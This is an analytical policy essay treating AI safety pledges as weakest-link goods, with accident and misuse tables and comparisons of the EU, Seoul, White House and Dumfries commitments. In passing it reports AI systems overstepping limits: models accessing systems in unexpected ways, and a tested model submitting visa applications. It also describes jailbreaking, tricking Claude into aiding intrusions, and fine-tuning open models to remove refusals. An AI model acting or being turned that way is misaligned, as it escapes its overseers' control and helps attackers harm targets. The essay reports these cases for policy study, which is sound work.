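He was fairly hopeful about weakest-link goods. A resident who skimps on the wall gets flooded along with everyone else, so free-riding doesn't benefit them. But a resident whose neighbours have built one-metre walls gains nothing by building a three-metre one. Residents could therefore all build low walls or all build high ones, depending on what they expect the others to build.

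Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested a similar situation in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned $1.30 a round if they all chose 7 and $0.70 if they all chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only $0.10. Within a few rounds, the lowest choice in every group was 1. Pairs who kept the same partner mostly reached 7, so coordination may be easier for AI because only a few companies develop the most advanced models.

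But AI developers have less reason than the islanders to match each other's efforts. If a careless developer's model helps somebody attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Fines and lawsuits can create some of the incentive that the islanders had because of the sea, but only if the law applies to the developer.

### What are four signatures out of five worth?

Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and following a code reduces this to 1%. If the accidents are independent and *k* developers sign, the chance of at least one accident is

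1 − 0.99ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁻ᵏ

| Developers that sign | Chance of an accident in a year | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 18% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 38% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 58% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 78% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 100% |

Each developer's signature adds about the same amount to the gain, and four signatures bring 78% of it. One developer's abstention matters here, but no more than any other developer's would.

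The result changes if the developer that doesn't sign is unusually careless. Suppose it has a 15% chance of an accident, while the other four start at 5% as before. The chance of at least one accident is 30.8% if nobody signs, 18.3% if the other four sign, and 4.9% if all five do. Four signatures now bring just under half of the risk reduction that five would. A regulator should therefore ask how risky the missing developer is before concluding that 80% participation is good enough.

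Misuse is different because the people who cause the harm can choose which model to use. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use AI for a serious attack, and at first they are spread evenly across the five models. An attempt succeeds 5% of the time with an unguarded model and 1% with a guarded one. Without a code, 50 attacks succeed each year, compared with 10 if all five developers sign. The following table shows what happens if four sign.

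| How misusers respond | Successful attacks | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches models | 18 | 80% |
| Half of those using guarded models switch | 34 | 40% |
| Everyone switches to the unguarded model | 50 | 0% |

The four signatories behave the same way in all three rows. In the last row, they would prevent nothing even if their own safeguards were perfect.

Not everybody would switch. Some people don't know which model has the weakest safeguards, and the least guarded model may also be less capable. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group had to trick the model into helping, though it could have downloaded an open-weight model that nobody was monitoring. It presumably wanted the more capable tool. But Anthropic can detect misuse only on its own service,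 so cases like this can't show how many attackers have already switched to other models.

Of the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess, help with weapons and help with cyberattacks come closest to the weakest-link case because they mainly involve misuse. Loss of human control is more like the accident example, since each developer's models add to the chance of something going wrong. Harmful manipulation can fit either case. A propagandist can pick the most compliant model, but a chatbot that manipulates its own users does harm roughly in proportion to their number. For that kind of manipulation, Meta's absence matters more than that of a little-known firm with an equally unsafe product.

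Some protection against AI misuse also has a best-shot element. If one developer's model finds a flaw in widely used software and the maintainers fix it, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw with any model. One developer's work can therefore reduce the damage attackers do with a rival's model.

### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

Open-weight models come closest to the last row of the misuse table, because a developer loses most of its control over a model once people have downloaded it. Users can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. If the developer later finds a dangerous capability, it can't recall the copies people already have.

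This problem doesn't depend only on who has signed. Mistral AI, which signed the EU code, releases open models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. A signatory has to assess such a model before release, when assessment matters most. Open models also have benefits, since outside researchers can study them without a company's permission and small firms can run them without sending private data to a supplier.

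The risk of misuse depends on how capable the best poorly guarded model is. In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of the year that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about four months to fourteen. Such estimates depend on benchmarks, and a model can be close to the leaders in mathematics but further behind in biology or hacking.

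If the unguarded model is less capable, the signatories' safeguards still prevent some harm. In the misuse example, suppose an attempt with the abstainer's model succeeds 3% of the time instead of 5%. When four developers sign, everyone switches to the weaker model and 30 attacks succeed, compared with 50 if everyone would otherwise have used the leading models. That reduction of 20 is half of what would be gained by bringing the number down to 10.

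The gap also gives defenders time. If a leading model can do something dangerous in January and an open-weight model catches up in August, safeguards on the leading model keep that capability from attackers for seven months. That may be long enough to fix a set of software flaws, but not to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. An abstainer could therefore be fairly unimportant for some cyberattacks but very important for biological weapons.

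Some evidence suggests that Chinese models have had weaker safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. This result covers only one Chinese developer and comes from an agency of a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival. All of the companies have since released newer models.

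In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed domestic AI safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. Their absence from the EU code therefore doesn't mean they reject every voluntary commitment.

The AI Act covers Chinese developers that place models on the EU market, but it is a weaker substitute for their signatures on the code than for Meta's. The Commission can fine Meta, which has a large European business to lose. It has less leverage over a company that earns little in Europe. It can order a firm to withdraw a model from the EU, but an attacker can still download a copy elsewhere and use it against a European target. A developer that stayed out of the European market altogether would have no obligations to the EU and could still be the weakest link.

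### When a rival lowers its guard

A developer that abstains can also allow some signatories to relax their own safeguards by triggering their marginal-risk clauses, which count only the risk a developer adds to what its rivals have already created. Companies often revise the documents containing these clauses, so the comparison below gives the date of each version.

| Developer and version | What triggers the clause | What the developer may do | Conditions |
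|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant developers don't adopt similar protections | Reconsider whether to adopt the framework's own protocols | The clause sets none |
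| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Lower the safeguards it requires | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest about what happens afterwards, because OpenAI has to remain safer than the rival. Google DeepMind's is the broadest, because it applies if other developers fail to do something similar, even if nobody makes a dangerous release. Anthropic's clause could take effect before the rival had passed the threshold, but it committed the company to asking for regulation, which might bring the rival under the same rules.

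Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had addressed competitors' behaviour in a footnote, but the new one is structured to separate what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The earlier policy had also barred Anthropic from training more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

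These clauses make some sense for misuse. If criminals can get the same help from an unguarded model, a second company's safeguards prevent little harm and may annoy many honest customers. A company that says in advance when it would relax its rules is also more open than one that promises never to relax them and later does.

Clauses that let a signatory relax its safeguards to match a rival's make much less sense for accidents. Each careless developer adds a separate chance that a model might escape human control. In the accident example, four signatories and one abstainer have a combined 8.7% chance of an accident. If one signatory relaxes to match the abstainer, the chance rises to 12.4%. A rival's behaviour is therefore no reason to drop measures against loss of control, and a well-drafted clause would apply only to misuse.

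A clause can also lead firms to drop their safeguards one after another. Suppose firm A abstains. Firm B will drop its safeguards if one rival has none, C if two have none, D if three have none and E if four have none. A's decision therefore leads B, C, D and E to drop theirs in turn, and the chance of an accident rises from 8.7% back to 22.6%. If B had waited until two rivals had no safeguards, all four would have kept theirs.

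A condition like OpenAI's would limit the damage. If the four signatories relaxed only partway, to a 3% chance of an accident each, the overall chance would be 15.9%. The code would still achieve 38% of its possible gain, less than half of what it achieved before they relaxed. The condition only requires each firm to stay safer than the rival that triggered the clause, so standards could fall again if that rival became more careless.

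The developer itself also decides whether the rival's model is comparable, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker and whether the extra risk is small. It has a commercial interest in all three answers and may know little about the rival's internal safeguards. ACEA, by contrast, could reopen its target only after a joint analysis with the Commission. Even if each developer sincerely believed it was adding only a little risk, several developers together could add a lot.

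Legal support for marginal-risk clauses is mixed. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that relaxes its safeguards under a clause in its framework may still be following the framework. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their own models and doesn't explicitly allow for what competitors do. The AI Office's view that signatories should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances fits that wording, but the Office hasn't said publicly which circumstances would qualify.

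### Would a broader but weaker pledge be safer?

The trade-off between breadth and depth also depends on the type of harm. For example, four of the five developers might sign a strict code that lowers each signatory's failure rate from 5% to 1%, or all five might sign a weaker pledge that lowers it to 3%.

| | Strict code, four sign | Weaker pledge, all five sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident in a year | 8.7% | 14.1% |
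| Successful attacks if every misuser picks the least guarded model | 50 | 30 |

The strict code protects better against accidents but worse against misuse than the weaker pledge. To match the strict code on accidents, the pledge would have to bring every developer down to about 1.8%, and it would then no longer be very weak. A government worried about both needs strict rules for the developers it can persuade and at least basic safeguards from the rest.

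Three pledges outside EU law have tried to bring in more of the leading developers.

| Pledge | Signatories | Duties | Monitoring | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first and later 20, including Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI of China | Publish a safety framework, set limits for severe risks, and don't develop or deploy a model that can't stay within them | Companies publish their own frameworks and progress | None |
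| White House commitments, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI | Internal controls, a monitoring team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that the company hires | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No published list | Ten general principles | None | None |

### The Seoul commitments

Companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. On paper, these commitments are the deepest of the three, because companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below the limits they have set. They also have the broadest participation. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed at the start, and MiniMax and 01.AI, also Chinese, joined later.

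The signatories were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 signatories. The eight signatories missing from its count included Mistral AI, Samsung and the three Chinese companies. Developers that European and American schemes rarely reach had signed the pledge, but most of them hadn't yet published a framework.

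Each company also chooses its own limits. A promise to stop at a limit is demanding only if the limit is low enough to matter and hard for the company to move. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all counted as having published frameworks, and those frameworks contained the clauses about rivals. A company could therefore satisfy the Seoul commitments while keeping the right to relax its safeguards in response to a firm that had never signed.

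### The White House commitments

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House commitments on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that an outside auditor is to assess whether a company's internal controls work. A committee of the company's board then reviews the internal and outside auditors' reports. The text leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law.

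The signatories include the two largest Western developers that haven't signed the whole EU code. Meta signed, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord after proposing it at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the EU code, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. Nvidia signed the accord but not the EU code. No Chinese developer signed the accord. The accord therefore filled one gap in coverage and left others, and a firm that helps write a pledge can make sure the terms are acceptable to it.

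The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and they agreed on the deadlines that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
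| End of 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt internal standards that set a minimum for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check some of these steps, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of December. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the board committee's meeting is only an aim. The minimum standards are "internal", so six companies could adopt six different minimums, and in a weakest-link situation the lowest would matter most.

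The controls do address an important risk. Companies must announce a process for checking their models' alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended. One purpose is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI and Anthropic had accidents of this kind in the summer. Every additional signatory should help with such accidents, even if others stay out.

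But auditing a company's controls is different from testing its models. An auditor might find that a company followed its procedure perfectly and that the procedure missed a dangerous capability. The EU code requires outside evaluation of the model itself. Signing the White House commitments therefore doesn't make up for Meta's decision not to sign the EU code, though a good auditor could uncover some of the problems that an outside evaluation would.

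Reports differ on how firmly the deadlines bind the companies. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one, so the two descriptions differ little in practice. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the September agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

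The threat of future legislation is also weak for now. Duball notes that when the companies signed, Trump still opposed a federal AI law and Congress was deadlocked. The accord suggests that its steps might become law, but European carmakers faced a stronger threat in 1998 and still fell short.

The administration has other ways to put pressure on developers. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the task force told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes the task force's first action to an incident in which, according to the State Department, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. A government that can embarrass a company or refuse it contracts has some influence without a formal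 penalty. But it can also use that influence on companies that didn't sign the accord, so the accord isn't necessarily what makes companies behave.

The outside auditor is probably the biggest change for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already had safety teams and published frameworks. The accord may require more of companies that had done less. That would help against misuse, where raising the lowest standard does the most good. The accord's value will depend on what the auditors can see and what companies do after a bad report.

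### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles held in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks and published it on 4 December. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose staff took part.

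It is unclear whether any company signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several companies signatories. The foundation describes them only as participants and contributors, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that the principles have no list of signatories. The foundation's description is safer to follow. Without a list, nobody can say who is missing, and a company can praise the principles without promising anything.

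The ten principles are too general to measure compliance against. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", for human control where the stakes are highest, and for developers to address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). They also cover the environment, work, education and the fair distribution of AI's benefits. One principle is that caution at the frontier is common sense, according to Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026). An outsider couldn't use that to decide whether a developer had tested a model enough before releasing it.

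The foundation says the principles are meant to help companies and governments ask the right questions, not to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge them as a failed code. But they have almost no depth by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's definition, because a company could carry on as before and still say it agreed with all ten. They would do little about either kind of harm unless a government turned them into specific duties.

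Britain may try to do something like that when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. ABC News reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify an AI agreement at the group's summit in Manchester. China belongs to the G20, so such an agreement could reach the developers missing from both the EU code and the White House commitments. Even a modest common rule, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing its weights, could reduce misuse more than further tightening the EU code for its current signatories alone.
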